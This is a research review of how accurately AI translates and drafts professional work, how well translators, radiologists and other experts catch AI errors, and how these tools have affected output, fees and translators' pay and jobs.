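Agencies have also begun using language models to correct machine translations before a person sees them. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) tested such a system at their employer, the translation company Welocalize. They ran automatic metrics on 71,262 segments from real jobs, translated from English into ten languages. Sixty professional translators then assessed a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced each version.

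| System | Ranked in top place | Share of all major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, corrected by a language model | 57% | 13.7% |
| Translation memory and machine translation, corrected by a language model | 47% | 21.7% |
| Google Translate alone | 44% | 20.1% |
| Language model translating directly | 41% | 19.7% |
| DeepL alone | 38% | 25.0% |

Welocalize's system had an advantage in the comparison because it had style guides and examples of good translations, which Google Translate and DeepL did not. But the language model that translated from scratch had them too and did no better than Google Translate, so correcting an existing draft itself seems to have helped.

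The second row is the company's usual working setup. It scored slightly better than the first on the automatic metrics but had many more serious errors. Its good scores are probably due in part to exact matches with earlier human translations, which supplied 36% of its segments. Fuzzy matches made up 19% of segments but 33% of serious errors, about twice the rate of the other segments. For example, if the stored sentence has "before meals" and the new one has "after meals", the draft is fluent but wrong, and the language model may not correct it.

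The study did not time translators. Better drafts may save time, but the remaining errors could be harder to find if they are fewer and read well.

### Errors that fluent text conceals

AI translation drafts now usually read smoothly, unlike those from older systems, which often had obviously broken grammar. Many of the remaining errors are visible only to someone who compares the translation with the original.

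Omissions can be hard to notice because the remaining text can be flawless. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan that told patients who felt unwell to take their rescue medication. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the instruction.

A wrong term can be just as hard to notice. In another of their examples, parents had to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feed. The term was translated as "test tube". Terminology errors made up 32% of Google Translate's errors in the Welocalize study, more than any other category.

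Reversed meaning often results from one wrong or missing word, such as a dropped "not" or "increase" for "decrease". The sentence remains grammatical and may be plausible. In the Dutch experiment, the planted errors included reversed statements, and translators left more than a third of all planted errors uncorrected when they had no highlights.

Inconsistency is visible only across a whole document. A contract might call the same person "the tenant" in one clause and "the occupier" in another, and a court could read these as two people. Each sentence is acceptable by itself, so an annotator who scores isolated segments will find nothing wrong. *APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of post-edited English–Spanish healthcare texts, assigned each document to one post-editor so that researchers can study how such problems spread. A third linguist then checked the terminology across the translations.

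### Serious errors in medical instructions

Martos and colleagues compared professional translations with unedited output from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. The source texts were 34 sets of discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, divided into 148 passages. Translators who did not know which versions were machine-translated judged whether each error could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

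| Share with a clinically important error | AI, passages | Professional, passages | AI, whole instructions | Professional, whole instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Chinese machine translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy (accuracy and completeness), but more than half the passages contained an error that mattered for care. A hospital that saw only the average score might well approve the tool.

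Errors also accumulate over a document. Only 7% of the Spanish passages had an important error, but 24% of the full sets of instructions, which are what families take home, had at least one. For professional translations the figure was 12% of sets, but with 34 sets the difference could be chance. The professionals' error rates in the other languages are high enough to suggest that the graders were strict, so the comparison between the columns is more informative than any single figure.

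The hospital had chosen a neural translation model over a large language model, partly because it feared hallucinations. A small later study, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this caution may have been misplaced. It tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Their average scores were close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5 respectively, but the translators who graded the texts found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4.

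Each tool produced only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12, so the result does not establish that ChatGPT-4 was safe. To measure rare errors, researchers need far more texts and should report the worst results separately. For example, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports the share of sentences with a critical error for each language and system, as well as the average score.

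All these hospital tests used unedited output, but US rules require human review when critical documents are machine translated. Many patients, however, get no translation at all. In one study cited by Wu and colleagues, only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in that language. For a Spanish speaker, a machine translation may well be safer than an English page. But a Somali translation with an important error in nine out of ten passages could be worse than none, because the family has no reason to doubt it.

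### One wrong pronoun in an asylum claim

A seemingly minor translation error can decide an asylum case, because officials compare an applicant's statements and treat contradictions as a sign of lying. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan whose claim a US court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A translator later checked the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

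An annotator might mark that pronoun as a single error in an otherwise readable statement. The judge could not see the mistake because the English was fluent, and the applicant could not catch it because she did not read English. Such reports show how a translation error can do damage, but not how often this happens.

### Languages with little training data

Translation models learn largely from existing translations, and there are far more of these for Spanish than for Somali. The researchers at Seattle Children's had 1,917 of the hospital's own translated documents to adapt the Spanish model and 216 to adapt the Chinese one. They could not adapt the Somali model because Microsoft had not enabled the option, and the tool did worst in Somali.

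Large language models still translate some languages less accurately than others. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals on discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

Newer results are more encouraging. *HealMed* (2026), which evaluates language models in medicine, had experts rate machine translations of its test material into eight languages. The average ratings were 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.88 for completeness, with Swahili lowest on every measure. The experts then changed 1% of the words in Spanish, 9.1% in Thai and 12.1% in German, though the German figure includes formatting corrections. Different experts rated each language, so some of the variation may come from stricter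 reviewers. Test material is also probably tidier than hurried clinical notes, so these scores may not carry over to hospitals.

The amount of training data explains only part of the difference between languages. In DivEMT, mBART-50 was trained on similar amounts of text in all six languages, yet it made translators 95% faster in Italian and only 10% faster in Arabic. The gains tended to be smaller for languages less related to English or with more complex word forms.

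Even among widely used languages, the number of errors is a poor guide to the risk. In the Welocalize study, Korean had few errors overall, but a relatively large share were serious, while Spanish had many errors, mostly mild. The best system also made more major or critical errors in texts about medical devices (0.22 per segment) than in marketing texts (0.06).

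## How well do professionals catch the errors of an AI they are checking?

Hospitals, law firms and translation agencies rely on qualified people to correct the AI's mistakes. In experiments, people checking AI output missed many errors. Translation students failed to fix about half or more of the errors in machine drafts, and radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion even with the image in front of them. Most of the experiments were small, and several included far more AI errors than a working tool would make.

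### When checking pays

Using an AI draft saves time if checking and repairing it takes less time, on average, than doing the work from scratch. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a memo. Checking an AI draft takes 25 minutes, and 40% of drafts need repairs that take 30 minutes on average. The expected total is 25 + 0.4 × 30 = 37 minutes. With the same repairs, the draft would save time as long as checking took less than 48 minutes.

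There is a separate condition for quality:

Errors left = errors in the AI's draft × share the checker misses + errors the checker adds

Checking improves quality only if this total is lower than the number of errors the professional would make alone. Suppose the lawyer makes 14 errors per 100 memos when writing from scratch, and the AI makes 40 per 100 drafts. Thirty of those are obvious, such as a wrong name, and the lawyer misses 10% of them. Ten are subtle, such as a real case that does not support the argument, and the lawyer misses 70%. The lawyer also adds two errors, as the law students did who weakened strong memos while revising them. The second column shows what happens if a better model makes fewer obvious errors:

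| Per 100 memos | First model | Better model | Better model, less careful checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors in drafts | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Obvious errors missed | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Subtle errors in drafts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle errors missed | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Errors the lawyer adds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors left | 12 | 9.5 | 14 |

The better model makes 63% fewer errors, but the finished memos contain only 21% fewer. The lawyer is just as careful but misses half of the errors instead of a quarter, because most of the errors the better model still makes are subtle.

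People may also check less carefully when errors are rare. The lawyer finds an error every 83 minutes of checking with the first model, but only every five and a half hours with the better one. Someone who has found nothing all morning may start to skim, and in the last column skimming wipes out the gain over writing from scratch. False citations often reached courts because nobody had opened the cited case, which makes the share missed 100%.

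### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were shown suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

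| Mammograms graded correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm, because the comparison is with readings that had a correct suggestion, which may have helped the radiologists, rather than with unaided readings. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a tool in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

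*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that an AI's false findings swayed less experienced readers more. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group made only 30 such readings under each condition, so the difference between groups is more certain than its exact size.

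A missing alert can mislead professionals as much as a false one. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations. The researchers had again deliberately included many AI errors. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This supports the concern that omissions in a draft report are harder to catch than false findings.

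People also defer to other people. In another experiment covered by the review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found a difference among 1,339 Greek teachers, but only for one kind of error. Each teacher reviewed a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10 and was told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

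When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if the label named a colleague and 1.58 if it named an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap with the AI label, comes from a statistical model, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the work deserved only a 2, the label made no significant difference. Under either label, the teachers removed only about half of the three-point error in the harsh mark, even though they had a list showing which of the five answers were right.

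### Errors planted in draft reports

A draft report gives the radiologist more to check than a single suggestion does. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from a standard template describing a normal chest and others from a simulated AI draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to build the drafts from the original reports and to plant one to three errors in half of them.

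The median time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, so the time condition was met even with frequent errors. Reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the draft. That is about 11 errors in 29 reports and 8 in 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If the planted errors were spread evenly, about 15 of the 30 assisted reports started with at least one, for a total of 15 to 45 errors. The readers must have corrected many of them, since the finished reports had only eight significant errors, but the paper doesn't report a catch rate, and some planted errors may have been too minor to count. The drafts were otherwise accurate, and may also have been better than those of a real tool.

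One reader, whose average fell from 717 seconds to 398, accounted for most of the time saved. Another reader's average rose from 947 seconds to 1,015, although the median fell slightly. Three of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, and a fourth had co-founded it. The experiment suggests that checking can save time without a large loss of quality, but three readers are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

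### Students correcting machine translations

Translation studies provide actual numbers for every part of the quality condition. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, had 20 students correct ChatGPT's Spanish version of a 127-word German news story about inflation. The researchers marked 132 errors and changes:

| What happened | Number | Share |
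|---|---|---|
| Student corrected a ChatGPT error | 37 | 28.0% |
| Student left a ChatGPT error | 23 | 17.4% |
| Student replaced a ChatGPT error with another error | 7 | 5.3% |
| Student turned correct text into an error | 28 | 21.2% |
| Student replaced correct text with other correct text | 37 | 28.0% |

ChatGPT made 67 errors, or 50.8% of the items marked. The students fixed 37 of them and failed to fix the other 30 (45%). They also added 28 errors by over-editing, so the finished texts contained 58 errors, only 13% fewer than ChatGPT had made.

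The students were better at correcting surface errors than errors that required a close reading of the German. They corrected seven typographical errors but only three verb tense errors, and left nine tense errors unchanged. Their German was closer to lower-intermediate than to the level the course aimed for, so professionals would probably do better.

All 132 items came from 12 of the students. The paper says the other eight made only correct and necessary changes, but the researchers would have counted those as corrections too. It seems unlikely that ChatGPT gave those eight students flawless drafts when the others' drafts averaged more than five errors, so the marking probably missed something and the 45% is a rough figure.

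Fluent drafts can make errors harder to notice. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied, natural French. Six master's students corrected each version.

| Average per text | Literal draft | Fluent draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
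| Share left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Share successfully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Errors left untouched | 15 | 17 |
| All problems left, including new errors | 27 | 22 |

The fluent draft started with seven fewer errors than the other draft, but students left two more errors uncorrected in it. For example, it had dropped the word "European" from a phrase about public opinion, and three of the six students did not restore it. The final texts from the fluent draft still had fewer errors, mostly because students changed less and so introduced fewer of their own. These texts were not necessarily better, since the annotators considered some of the fluent draft's errors more serious. Only six students worked on each version, so differences between the students may also explain part of the result.

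### Auditors and AI advice

Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, they plan to have auditors either estimate a bank's loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. They predict that auditors who use AI will be less motivated and will show poorer judgment on a later task. No results appear to have been published, and the experiments would not measure how many AI errors auditors catch, because the researchers chose a task that the AI can complete without human help.

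Existing audit experiments point to a different problem, which is that auditors discount good advice. Holmstrom and Peters cite earlier work showing that auditors give less weight to evidence contradicting a client's estimate when the evidence comes from an AI instead of a human specialist. *Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025) reports two further experiments in which auditors who felt their digital skills were inadequate discounted a specialist's advice more when it relied more heavily on AI. The effect weakened when the auditors first affirmed their traditional audit skills. Gies College of Business (2026) describes the discounted advice as high quality, so the extra scepticism made the auditors judge it less accurately.

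### Why a person plus AI can do worse than AI alone

A checker can catch most of an AI's errors and still lower overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in 20, including 8 of the 10 it got wrong. The doctor corrects 8 errors but changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 86%. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they overrule.

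In the Dratsch experiment, inexperienced readers may have done worse than if they had copied every AI suggestion. If the experiment's percentages apply to the 40 test mammograms, these readers got about 62% right overall, while the suggestions were right 70% of the time. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones. Very experienced readers got about 71% right, barely more than they would have by copying every suggestion.

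Agarwal and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment with chest X-rays that radiologists can also give a good AI prediction too little weight. The radiologists treated the prediction and their own opinion as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. A misleading shadow in that image could cause both to be wrong, so agreement between them should add less confidence than agreement between independent opinions.

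In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, fifty doctors worked through written cases in general diagnosis with their usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the benefit to doctors ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so a modest improvement is possible. Doctors with GPT-4 may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

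A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. The medical reference service epocrates, summarising what appears to be the same analysis, reports that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but that the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Even then, the combination can do better than the person working without AI, so the result is not a reason to take the AI away.

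Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, suggests that the AI's lead can be large. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the experiment. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with the full case file supplies only the information requested, and invents a plausible result if the file doesn't contain one. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes expensive tests of little value.

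The scores in the published version appear in 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report by the Korean news site iNews24:

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult published cases, doctors without reference materials | 83% | 22% |
| The same cases, doctors with textbooks and web searches | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

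The test compared AI with doctors, so it does not show how well doctors would do with the system's help. The same report notes that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. A study with real patients is planned at a Boston hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in another test, on emergency cases, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right 67% of the time and doctors 55%.

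The results still make it harder to justify the usual form of human checking, in which a doctor can overrule the AI, for this kind of task. The more accurate the AI is compared with the doctor, the more often a doctor who overrules it will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Where the combination beats both

People and AI do best together when they make different mistakes and the person can easily check the AI's answer. Both were true in the three-centre study of lung clots, in which the combination made far fewer errors than either alone. A radiologist could dismiss the AI's false alarms by looking at the marked spot, and the AI could mark clots the radiologist had missed.

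AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, and *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this is because detections are easier to check. Looking at a marked spot takes seconds, but judging whether a proposed diagnosis fits a complicated history takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. The review presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has compared the two kinds of task directly.

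Results from routine practice at Northwell Health support using radiologists and AI together to detect lung clots. Carey reports that, among 3,137 scans with a clot, radiologists missed about 94 (3%) that the AI caught, and the AI missed about 392 (12.5%) that radiologists caught. Northwell had experts review only the scans on which the two disagreed. This takes much less work than reading every scan twice, but it cannot reveal cases where both make the same error.

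### Do professionals lose the skill to check?

A person who relies on AI for years may become worse at finding its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma when working without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI detection with the three months after.

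*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The review's main criticism is that the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the patients' risk or the season. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it could not separate these differences from the effect of the tool. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or looked less carefully because they had grown used to prompts. Experienced doctors seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months, so a change in attention is at least as plausible.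 Their attention might recover quickly once they stopped using AI, but the study did not follow them for long enough to find out.

There is even less evidence for other professions. Law students who had used Gemini for one memo did no worse on the next without it, but that test covered only a few hours. A better study would randomly assign professionals to months of work with or without AI, then test everyone without it. For now, lasting loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is weak.

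### Which remedies help?

Deciding before consulting the AI lets professionals form an independent opinion. In the German PRAIM study, a "safety net" that worked this way helped radiologists find more cancers. However, deciding first does not fully prevent automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms, saw the AI's output and reconsidered. Some changed their grade because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept their grade but their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

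The method also takes time. It is practical for a mammogram that takes seconds to read, but a lawyer who writes a memo before opening the AI's draft loses the 60 minutes the draft was supposed to save.

Warnings make people more likely to notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with about 200 people, 93% of those who had been warned said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, it is much easier to say that one noticed mistakes than to correct a particular one. Training may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

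A firm could measure its own catch rate by planting test errors in everyday work, as long as someone removes any that checkers miss. It would need many test errors to get a useful figure. If a checker finds 15 of 20, the observed rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. With 150 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 68% to 81%. The measured rate may also be too high, because invented errors can be easier to spot than real ones, and people who know that tests are coming may check more carefully, though that extra care would be a benefit if it lasted.

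Showing checkers where the AI is uncertain can direct their attention to likely errors. Highlights helped translators fix more planted errors but did not save time, and less experienced accountants sometimes accepted entries that their software had marked as doubtful. Such signals also do not help checkers find errors the AI makes with high confidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, written explanations add another risk, because a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Links to the exact passage behind each claim are more useful because they make checking faster.

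Professionals who check an AI's output one case at a time cannot see some of its failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed a false alert could not know how many others were false, or how many patients with sepsis had never triggered one. Hospitals can find that out only by comparing the tool's output with what happened to many patients.

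## How widely do firms use these tools, and has it changed output, fees or jobs?

Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, and so do nearly all law students who work at a firm over the summer. Faster tasks have so far done little to raise radiology departments' output or reduce the need for radiologists. But some agencies have cut translators' rates by half or more, and translators make up a smaller share of the American workforce than they did five years ago.

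### Who uses AI, and who asked them

Surveys might define use differently, counting a lawyer who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email, a firm that has bought licences, or an agency that runs every text through machine translation first. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell the software.

Radiology has the most reliable figure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* covers every National Health Service (NHS) radiology department in the UK, so enthusiasts can't skew it by being readier to answer. In late 2025, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the college's announcement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Heads of department also said how each use had affected workloads over the previous year:

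| Use of AI | Departments using it | Of those, workload fell | Of those, workload rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 15% |
| Taking images | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Putting urgent scans first | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 0% |

The college concludes that AI may help most where hospitals use it least, as in drafting reports, but its evidence for this comes from very few departments. The 52 English hospital trusts that froze recruitment were 39% of the English trusts that replied, and England supplied just over 80% of all replies, so roughly 160 departments replied. On that estimate, about 18 used AI for drafting, and about four of those said it reduced their workload.

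Figures for the United States are less direct, because they count the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows companies to sell, not how many hospitals use them. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives a total of 1,614 in September 2026, of which 76%, or about 1,230, were for radiology. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Three scanner manufacturers held 283 authorisations by the end of March, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Some AI works inside the scanner, where a radiologist may not notice it.

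Authorisation is also weak evidence of benefit. Most devices reach the market through a streamlined route for products similar to existing ones (Mesko, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Lunde could link only 34 of those 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians said they used AI professionally. The survey covered all specialties, and most of the use was for documentation and summaries. Rad AI, which sells radiology reporting products, forecasts that they will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million examinations a year (Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*,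 2026). The forecast is based on customers who have chosen the products and doesn't show how many reports will start from an AI draft.

Hicks cites a 2026 Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at a firm for the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The figure doesn't show how often they used it or whether the results reached a client.

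Surveys of AI use among lawyers in general give conflicting results. The Daily Perspective's *Lawyers are quietly testing AI to reshape the profession* (2026) cites Thomson Reuters, which found that 28% of law firms were actively using AI, Clio, which found that 79% of legal professionals used it in their firms, and Wolters Kluwer, which found that more than 90% of lawyers used at least one AI tool. A likely reason for the gap is that Thomson Reuters counted firms while the other two counted people, who can use a chatbot even if their firm hasn't adopted one. Commercial interest alone can't explain the gap, because all three companies sell legal software.

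The same article reports that 50% of English barristers use AI tools but only 2% have made them part of their formal operations. These figures are rough at best, because the article was written by an AI program and doesn't name the survey they came from. The difference is plausible, though, since most barristers are self-employed and can try a tool without asking anyone.

*Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals by the research company IDC, sponsored by Caseware, which sells audit software. Two-thirds (66%) said AI was part of their firm's strategy, widely used in selected functions or in a pilot, so the figure would include any firm that had a strategy but no working software. EY's rollout of AI agents in the software its auditors already use is better evidence of routine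 use, although it doesn't show how much of an audit the agents do.

Translation agencies seem to have changed their routine work the most. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 newsletter, reports that many agencies no longer pay people to translate subtitles from scratch. Instead, they send freelancers a machine translation to correct, and more companies are starting to skip the correction. The report is based on interviews with translators and doesn't include an estimate of how many agencies work this way.

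### What a faster task does to a working week

Suppose a lawyer spends 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, drafting memos, and AI cuts the time for each memo by 40%. That saves 4.8 hours, or 12% of the week. If the lawyer spends the saved time on the same mix of work, total output rises by 13.6%. If "40% faster" instead means 40% more memos per hour, the saving is 3.4 hours and output rises by 9.4%. Even a tool that wrote perfect memos instantly could raise output by no more than 43%, because the other 28 hours of work would remain.

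A firm gets extra output from AI only if the next person in the process has time to handle it. Say a group of associates writes ten memos a week and a partner has time to review ten. With AI the associates could write eleven, but the firm would still deliver ten until the partner found more time. If AI drafts needed closer reading, the firm would deliver fewer than ten.

Nearly a third of the radiology departments that use AI to help take images said it had increased their workload, possibly because faster scanners produce more scans for radiologists to report.

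For comparison, a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the benefit to users may have been smaller still. Programmers can run automatic tests on new code, whereas a person has to read a legal memo or compare a radiology report with the scan. Review could therefore limit output sooner in these professions than in software.

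Hourly billing can also remove the incentive to save time. A ten-hour memo at £200 an hour brings in £2,000. If AI cuts the work to six hours, the bill falls to £1,200. To avoid losing £800, the firm has to sell the four spare hours, raise its rate to about £333, or charge a fixed fee and keep the saving. A firm with more work than it can handle loses nothing, because it can bill those hours to another client.

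Some law firms reward the use of AI. The Daily Perspective reports that the British firm Shoosmiths added £1 million to its bonus pot for staff reaching a million prompts between them on Microsoft's Copilot. That is £1 a prompt, regardless of whether the answer was useful. The American firm Ropes & Gray encourages its junior lawyers to spend 20% of their billable time trying out AI. In a 40-hour week that would be eight hours, more than the 4.8 saved in the example, so the firm must be counting on larger savings later.

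### Hours, pay and fees in law and accounting

The best evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their earnings and hours. The surveys covered 11 occupations, including accountants and legal professionals. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of these occupations, and the researchers ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

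Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. That saving is unlikely to change salaries quickly. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before firms began giving whole stages of work to AI agents, so they are not conclusive evidence about current tools.

Lawyers report larger savings. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 62% said AI saved them between 6% and 20% of their week, in line with the 12% in the example. But these are the lawyers' own estimates, collected by a company that sells them software, and they don't show whether lawyers used the time to work fewer hours, bill other clients or spend longer on the same work.

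Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that lawyers will work more with AI. He cites Berkeley researchers who followed a 200-person technology company for eight months. Its employees worked faster with AI, took on colleagues' tasks, and worked into the evening without being asked. Martin sees the same temptations in law, where an associate with AI may attempt work once reserved for a senior lawyer. The prediction is reasonable, but he has no data on lawyers' hours, and he runs a company that sells legal AI.

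There seems to be no good public evidence that generative AI has lowered legal fees. The closest evidence in these professions comes from auditing between 2010 and 2019, when firms that hired more AI specialists later charged slightly lower fees and employed fewer junior accountants.

### Lower rates for translators

Translation agencies have cut translators' pay to reflect much of the time they expect the tools to save. The Financial Times reports that one large agency cut its offer to the Czech subtitle translator Petr Čermoch from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had halved their rates per word.

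Few translators can work fast enough to make up for cuts of that size. In the TranslateMedia records, post-editing was 66% faster than translating from scratch. At that speed, a translator on half the old rate earns 17% less per hour than before, and one whose rate has fallen as far as Čermoch's earns half as much. For English into Swedish, post-editing was slightly slower than translating from scratch, so a translator on half the old rate earns less than half as much per hour.

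These are individual accounts, and some agencies may have cut rates less. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the newspaper that checking a machine translation thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating. Lower rates push translators to check faster, which may lower quality because the errors left in fluent text are hard to spot. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work and that less experienced people are taking their place.

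American employment data show a similar decline. The number of interpreters and translators grew quickly until about 2010, then barely grew, and has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages are now consistently below the national average for the first time. These data cover only employees. Among freelancers, new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Without the same figure for other freelance work, it's hard to tell how much of that fall is specific to translation.

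### Has AI begun to displace translators?

The most careful study, *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), covers an older technology, Google Translate. It compares American regions after the service became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment in regions with higher uptake fell relative to the others.

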